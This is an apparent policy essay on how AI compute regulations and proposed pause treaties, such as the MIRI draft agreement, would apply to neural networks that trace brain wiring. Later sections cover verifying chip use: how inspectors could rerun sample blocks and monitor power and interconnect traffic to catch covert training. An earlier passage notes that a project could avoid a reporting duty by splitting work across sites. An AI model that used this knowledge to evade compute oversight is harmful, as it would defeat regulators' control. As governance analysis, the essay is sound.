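President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to covering brain mapping than any current rule, because it also applied to computing clusters. It required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that can be used in many contexts and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security (Federal Register, 2023). The reporting threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations until the Commerce Department set its own criteria.

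The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, presumably because such a model might help someone design a pathogen. It did not define "biological sequence data", but the term ordinarily means strings of letters representing DNA, RNA or proteins. Microscope images of brain tissue are biological data but not sequences. Even if a project labelled its neurons with RNA barcodes and read their sequences, its segmentation network would still learn mainly from images, and training it would take far fewer than 10^23 operations.

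The reporting duty applied only to developers of dual-use foundation models, and the Commerce Department read it that way when it proposed detailed rules in the Federal Register (2024). One clause set the interim threshold for "any model" trained with that much computing, so the threshold alone could in theory have covered a narrow model.

The order's rule on clusters was not limited to general-purpose models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". The more natural reading of those last words is that they describe what the hardware could do. On that reading, a cluster that only traced neurons would have counted too. But the words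 could also mean that the owner had to use the cluster for training.

A cluster of this size would contain about 100,000 H100s, counting each chip at its 16-bit peak speed, or 50,000 at its 8-bit peak, which is about twice as high. The table shows how many chips a project would need to make one pass at 8 × 8 × 40 nm within a year.

| Brain and method | Utilisation | H100s needed | Reportable cluster at 16-bit speed? |
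|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, flood-filling | 40% | 1,100 | No |
| Human, affinity | 40% | 26,000 | No |
| Human, affinity | 6% | 170,000 | Yes |
| Human, flood-filling | 40% | 2.6 million | Yes |

A project could have avoided the duty by taking longer or spreading the work over several sites, since separate machines can process separate blocks of tissue. But it would have had little reason to, because the owner only had to file a report and didn't need permission.

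The rules proposed in September 2024 would have made the reports quarterly. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the same thresholds for models and cluster speed, but a higher networking threshold of 300 gigabits per second. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rules as a proposal that November. The new administration revoked the order itself two months later, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes.

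### Could tracing count as training?

Running a finished segmentation network isn't training, because its parameters don't change. The 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP needed to run an affinity network over a human brain therefore don't count toward that network's training total. If the network kept learning from every voxel, the work would count as training and take about 10^27 FLOP. That exceeds every threshold in these laws, but a network that only labelled images would still fall outside the laws' definitions.

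Deciding what computing to count is harder when the output of segmentation trains another model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission expects providers to count all computing that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, including the generation of synthetic data. The rule fits Google's artificial neuron shapes well, because a generative model made them to help train a classifier. Making them took at most 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the classifier's total would remain below 10^23 FLOP even if all of that computing counted.

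A connectome is a less obvious case. Suppose a developer uses 10^22 FLOP to train a model of a brain on a finished map. The next table shows which thresholds the model would exceed if its total included the operations used for tracing.

| Map | Tracing (FLOP) | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| H01, a cubic millimetre of human cortex, flood-filling | 2.5 × 10^22 | None |
| Mouse brain, affinity | 1.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
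| Mouse brain, flood-filling | 1.4 × 10^25 | 10^23 and 10^25 |
| Human brain, affinity | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Human brain, flood-filling | 3.3 × 10^28 | 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 |

None of the finished reconstructions would take a model past even the lowest threshold, so the question concerns future maps.

There is a reasonable argument for counting the tracing. A neural network produces the segmentation, and the brain model could not learn from the map without it. If operations used to prepare data never counted, a developer could move much of the work out of the training run and report a smaller total. The Commission also seems willing to count work done on earlier models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as including the original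 model's compute in the total for a distilled model (one trained to imitate another). The 2023 US order also defined "synthetic content" broadly, as information that algorithms had generated or significantly modified, which could include a segmented image.

On the other hand, tracing is a form of measurement. Synthetic data normally consists of invented examples that stand in for real ones, whereas a connectome records the wiring of an actual brain, and the network that traces it is meant to add nothing. Tracing may also contribute too indirectly to the brain model's parameters to count. If the developer copies the wiring into the model as a fixed structure, the map determines which connections exist, but no training step updates them.

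Counting the tracing would also make the total a poor guide to what the model can do. The Commission uses training compute because it combines the number of parameters with the number of training examples, and tracing operations measure neither. Two identical brain models could have totals that differ by a factor of 100 only because one map was traced with a flood-filling network and the other with an affinity network. If the map were public, all the tracing compute would count toward every model trained on it, so a student who used a published human connectome to train a small network on a laptop would have to report more than 10^26 FLOP.

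The case against counting the computing used for tracing seems stronger, especially if the map was made for general scientific use. It is weaker if a single developer commissions the tracing solely to train one commercial model. The answer under the EU rules will remain unclear until the Commission or the Court of Justice addresses it.

The answer would matter only if the brain model were general-purpose. A model of a mouse brain that generates no language fails the Commission's usual test even at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A working emulation of a human brain could presumably talk, reason and learn many kinds of work. It would probably qualify however the operations were counted, because the Commission can treat a model as general-purpose below 10^23 FLOP if it is exceptionally capable for its compute.

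Counting the tracing would then trigger the presumption of systemic risk. The developer could argue that the emulation lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but would bear the burden of proof and have to meet the extra obligations while the Commission decided. Even if the tracing were not counted, the Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk on other grounds. An emulation built and used solely for scientific research should fall outside the Act altogether.

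In California and New York, the computing used for tracing probably doesn't count toward a model's training total. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, quotes the definition of a frontier model in New York's RAISE Act, which includes the computing for the original training run. California's SB 53 also includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Neither law lists data generation, though a regulator could argue that a list of what the total "shall include" need not be complete. Even if tracing counted, the model would still have to meet the definition of a foundation model, which requires training on a broad data set, and the wiring of a single brain probably isn't one.

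### Adapting a general-purpose model for proofreading

A laboratory that uses a general-purpose model without changing its parameters does not take over the developer's duties for that model. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 this way, giving the models a few solved examples with each question. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and under the EU guidelines a laboratory that does enough of it becomes the provider of a new model.

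The Commission sets the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute. If the open model with 12 billion parameters took 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the threshold would be about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. One pass over the ConnectomeBench2 training examples takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so the laboratory could go through them about 3,000 times before reaching the threshold.

Often the laboratory won't know how much computing the original training took and won't be able to estimate it. In that case the limit is a third of the relevant general threshold:

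| Original model | Limit for fine-tuning (FLOP) | One pass at 2,000 tokens per example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 12 billion parameters | 3.3 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^19 |
| General-purpose with systemic risk, 100 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^20 |

Both fine-tuning runs are hundreds or thousands of times below the limit, so the laboratory would not become a provider. If it fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's interface, it might not count as the modifier at all, because the developer would still control the model's parameters.

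A laboratory that exceeded the limit and released the model would have to document its changes, summarise the data it had added and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one would be presumed to pose it too, and the laboratory would have to notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. Posting the model in a public repository can count as placing it on the market. An open-source licence would remove some of the ordinary paperwork, unless the licence allowed only research use or the model posed systemic risk.

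Under California's law, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so an adapted version of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could still be a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model, which excludes a laboratory that contributes 10^20 operations. New York follows California on which models it covers, so the result there is probably the same.

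The June 2026 federal order requires nothing of the laboratory, but it could delay access to a new model while the government examines it. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current practice as close to requiring approval before release, although the order is worded as voluntary. Under that practice, a proofreading project that depended on the newest general model would have to wait for approval, but its segmentation networks could keep running.

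## Testing the pipeline against proposed caps for a pause on AI

Training a single segmentation network takes less computing than the training limits proposed for a pause on AI would allow. But the proposed limits on chips and running speed can restrict brain mapping, because tracing a large brain uses many chips for a long time.

### Training limits in the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, names this treaty as one deal that governments could negotiate after an immediate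 pause.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring above 10^22. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same three figures.

A computation counts as training only if it optimises a model's parameters, so tracing neurons with a finished network doesn't count. The highest estimate for training one segmentation network, 5 × 10^21 FLOP, is half the monitoring threshold, and the LICONN network's 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP is less than 3% of that threshold.

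A search for good training settings could still exceed the threshold. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", so a regulator would probably add up all the runs in a search. Thirty-eight full training runs of the LICONN network would pass 10^22 FLOP. The team would then have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. It would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

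Pretraining on unlabelled images could take more computing. Six passes over the MICrONS mouse volume with a billion-parameter network would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require monitoring. One pass over a whole mouse brain would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty would ban unless its technical body granted an exemption. That body may authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe, though the United States or China can veto the decision.

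The caps are more likely to affect general-purpose models used for proofreading. Training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft allows under monitoring. Training a model with 10^11 active parameters on the same data would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the draft prohibits. A project could still run models trained before the treaty.

The thresholds could also fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the monitoring threshold fell at that rate, it would reach 5 × 10^21 FLOP in under eight months and the LICONN total in a little over three years. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, partly to prevent such efficiency gains.

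### The limit on chips

Under the MIRI draft, any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100 chips, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, must be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

Several finished projects used more hardware than this. The table applies both tests to jobs described earlier, using the chips' published specifications.

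| Job | Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the LICONN flood-filling network | 32 V100s | 4 | 512 to 1,024 | No |
| Zebra finch test, single affinity network | 60 RTX 2080 Tis | 6.5 | 660 | No |
| Zebra finch test, flood-filling | 1,000 P100s | about 20 | 12,000 to 16,000 | Yes |
| Aligning a fly brain | 128 A100s (assumed) | 40 | at least 5,120 | Yes |
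| Aligning the MICrONS volume | 1,200 T4s | 79 | 19,200 | Yes |

The memory test matters most for older chips. Under the speed test alone, a laboratory could own about 240 T4s, but 80 of them already reach the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

Being above the limit doesn't make the work illegal. The treaty would let large data centres stay where they are, under their present owners, but they would be monitored. Smaller clusters above the limit might have to move into such a centre, and their owners would use them remotely. For a team that already rents cloud chips, the main change would be that inspectors could check what the chips were used for.

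### What 16 chips can do

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP per year

This is the most computing a laboratory could do with H100s outside a declared facility. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Scher and colleagues also mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision. The table shows how long one segmentation pass would take under each limit.

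| Job | FLOP | On 16 H100s | On 8 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, flood-filling | 2.8 × 10^21 | 5 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex (H01), flood-filling | 2.5 × 10^22 | 6 weeks | 3 months | 2 |
| Mouse brain, affinity, 8 × 8 × 40 nm | 1.4 × 10^23 | 8 months | 17 months | 11 |
| Mouse brain, affinity, 10 nm | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 28 |
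| Mouse brain, flood-filling, 8 × 8 × 40 nm | 1.4 × 10^25 | 70 years | 140 years | 1,100 |
| Human brain, affinity, 20 nm | 1.1 × 10^26 | about 500 years | about 1,000 years | about 8,000 |
| Human brain, affinity, 8 × 8 × 40 nm | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1,600 years | 3,300 years | 26,000 |

Either limit would barely affect fly research but would rule out reconstructing a human brain outside a declared facility. For a mouse brain, the result depends on how efficiently the network uses the chips. At the 6% utilisation of the zebra finch test, the pass at 8 × 8 × 40 nm would take 4.5 years on 16 H100s. If an H100 ran the U-Net that Wu and colleagues tested only ten times as fast as their T4 did, in line with the H100's faster memory, the pass would take about 44 years. Alignment and synapse detection would add to these times, and even at 40% utilisation all three stages would take a little over three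 years on 16 chips.

A project to reconstruct a human brain's wiring in one year would need about 8,000 H100s, roughly 500 times as many chips as the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities. At the 2025 price, they would cost about $250 million. The draft would also let the coalition's council limit the world's annual production of AI chips, so the project might have to compete with other approved uses for them.

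All these figures are provisional. Scher and colleagues call theirs guesses that need further study. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, offers its provisions only as an illustration.

### Aguirre's limit on running speed

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes much higher limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. The speed limit equals the combined peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. It applies to a whole AI system, which can consist of several connected networks and other software.

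Whether brain mapping reaches that speed depends on the project's deadline. The table shows the average speed needed to complete each job for a human brain in one year, using voxels of 8 × 8 × 40 nm.

| Job | Average speed (FLOP/s) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with an affinity network | 1.0 × 10^19 | 10% |
| The same, with alignment and synapse detection | 5 × 10^19 | 50% |
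| Proofreading with a large general model | 9.5 × 10^19 | 95% |
| Segmentation with a flood-filling network | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1,000% |

If a regulator treated the whole pipeline as one system, then for a human brain, alignment, affinity segmentation, synapse detection and proofreading would together take about a year and a half at the maximum speed allowed. Flood-filling alone would take about ten years. That long delay would not necessarily stop the project, since imaging a human brain would also take years. Flood-filling a mouse brain at the same speed would take less than two days.

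A regulator might instead treat each copy of the network as a separate system, because the copies work on different blocks of tissue and don't need to communicate. Each copy would then be far below the limit.

The training limit raises a different problem for anyone who later trains a model of a brain on the finished map. Aguirre counts every computation that contributed to a model, including data preparation and the work of earlier AI models. Tracing clearly counts toward the brain model's total under this definition, though it is unclear whether it does under EU law. Segmenting a human brain with an affinity network would use a third of the 10^27 FLOP limit, and adding alignment and synapse detection would bring the total to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over the limit.

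The count stops, however, where a human has made a significant change to the input. Human proofreaders might therefore reset the total to zero, while software making the same corrections would add to it. Joining the fragments by hand does not obviously make a brain model safer. A rule that treated maps of real tissue as measurements, like photographs or genome sequences, would avoid this inconsistency.

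### The 2026 proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

The heads of the leading AI companies have proposed slowing down, which is a much weaker measure than a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

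This speed limit is a waiting period and does not restrict FLOP/s. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Neither wait would apply to a segmentation network, or to a laboratory that used a new general model to proofread neurons, since proofreading doesn't help build the next frontier model.

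Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare models by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Pachocki also suggests common limits that no developer would cross until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If that is measured per token with natural logarithms, such a model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

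OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes OpenAI's second principle, that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes thinks this principle sets no limits, despite its fancy wording.

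A segmentation network has no perplexity on text, because it doesn't predict text. Some networks learn from brain images by predicting hidden parts of them, but their error scores are not comparable with a language model's. Perplexity is hard to compare even between language models. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. However perplexity is calculated, a limit on it would apply to language models, so it could delay a better general-purpose proofreader but not the tracing itself.

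### Why an exemption for scientific computing may not help

An exemption for non-AI computing, meant to protect scientific work such as weather simulation, might not cover brain mapping, even though it is also science. Most of brain mapping's work on AI chips is running neural networks, so an inspector who looked only at the type of computation would classify it as AI.

The MIRI draft allows lighter checks at sites that are unlikely to be used for AI, which might suit a weather centre but not a centre that runs segmentation networks all day. It would also let the technical body restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to separate AI from other work. An H100's peak speed at 64 bits is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. If a site had to use 64-bit numbers, which are common in physical simulations and rare in AI, a tracing job that takes one year at 16 bits could take about 15 years.

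Narrowing the definition of AI would solve only part of the problem. Scher and colleagues think their own definition may be too broad, and they don't want it to cover image recognition, which is similar to what segmentation networks do. But their chip rule depends on whether the hardware could train or run AI, so a laboratory with 17 H100s would still have to declare them.

The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, including scientific discovery, that doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. A team could therefore develop a better segmentation network, but this permission doesn't exempt the team's chips.

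For brain mapping, explicit permission to run named networks in declared facilities would be more useful than a general exemption for science. The permission should also cover the ordinary processors that turn affinities into fragments and join those fragments. The draft discourages keeping AI chips alongside unrelated non-AI hardware, although it doesn't treat this separation as strictly necessary.

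### What inspectors could check

Brain mapping should be easier to verify than most uses of AI chips, because the networks are small and don't change while they run. The LICONN network has about 1.1 million parameters, which fit in a file of under five megabytes. Inspectors could check whether this network had been trained further by comparing the version in use with a saved copy.

The pipeline's inputs (microscope images) and outputs (cell labels) are also easy to recognise. Inspectors could pick finished blocks at random, rerun the declared network on the same images and compare the labels, allowing for small rounding differences. The MIRI draft already lists rerunning declared work among its methods.

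A small sample is enough to test whether the declared work is genuine. If 1% of the blocks were not the real output of the declared network, the chance of finding at least one among 300 random blocks would be

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If each block contains a billion voxels, an affinity network would need about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to process all 300. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in about nine minutes.

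This confirms the declared work but doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors would compare the output with the chips' running time and power use. Affinity networks make this comparison harder because they may use from 6% to 40% of a chip's peak speed, so inspectors would first have to measure how fast the declared network runs on the facility's machines.

Slow connections between chips can provide further assurance that the chips aren't being used to train AI. Scher and colleagues point out that training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Segmentation works with slow connections because each chip can process its own block, but it needs a steady supply of images. At 40% utilisation, an H100 running an affinity network reads about 570 million voxels per second, or 4.6 gigabits per second of uncompressed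 images. Flood-filling needs a hundredth of that. A treaty could therefore restrict traffic between chips quite severely, but would have to leave enough capacity between the chips and the image store.

The tracing facility also doesn't need to train networks on site. A team can train a segmentation network on a few dozen chips elsewhere and send the finished file, so the treaty could ban all training at the facility with little effect on the project.

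### Whether a pause should allow reconstruction

One argument for permitting large-scale tracing during a pause is that a network that labels cell membranes can't write code or plan an attack. Another is that the pause might last for decades. In that case, brain emulation would be one of the few routes to greater intelligence that some supporters of a pause want to keep open, and a ban on large-scale tracing would close it. The computing could also be spread out to match the pace of imaging. Tracing a human brain at 20 nm over ten years would take about 800 H100s running continuously, which would be much easier to approve than the 8,000 needed to do it in one.

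The main objection is that a facility with 8,000 H100s could train a model past the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in under four days at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years, even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Inspectors at the large facility would therefore have to notice a violation within days, and governments would have to be ready to act on it. Every additional site also needs inspectors, and the draft requires countries to keep the number of sites small enough to monitor.

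Verification is also unproven. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless uses of AI are difficult to distinguish from dangerous ones. The MIRI draft requires chips to be switched off if inspectors can't get enough assurance about their use. In that case, a brain-mapping project would lose its computing even if it had done nothing wrong.

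Better tracing also depends partly on general AI research. Connectomics now uses vision transformers, self-supervised pretraining and language models that accept images, none of which were invented for neuroscience. An exemption for any research that improves tracing could therefore protect work on more capable general models. A pause that stopped that work would also slow progress in tracing, though existing affinity networks are already useful.

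If the finished map revealed how brains learn from so little data, AI developers might copy the method. Scher and colleagues warn that new approaches to AI would probably need far less computing than current ones, and that their proposed treaty might fail if such an approach emerged. Inspecting chips would not reduce this risk. The risk is speculative, since a wiring diagram alone may not reveal how a brain learns, but it is a better reason for caution about a human connectome than the segmentation networks are.

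A treaty written today might also be stricter than the 2025 draft. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through their own work. Amodei now wants a waiting period because models are helping to build their successors. Negotiators who shared that worry would probably want to limit how models run, and a broad limit could also cover segmentation.

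Supervised permission seems better than either a ban or an exemption, because it directly addresses the worry about chips and the networks are unusually easy to check. Nobody is ready to image a whole human brain, so negotiators don't have to approve thousands of chips at the start. A mouse brain needs far fewer. The MIRI draft provides for a review every three years, so governments could allow a mouse project first and use what inspectors learn to decide about a human one.
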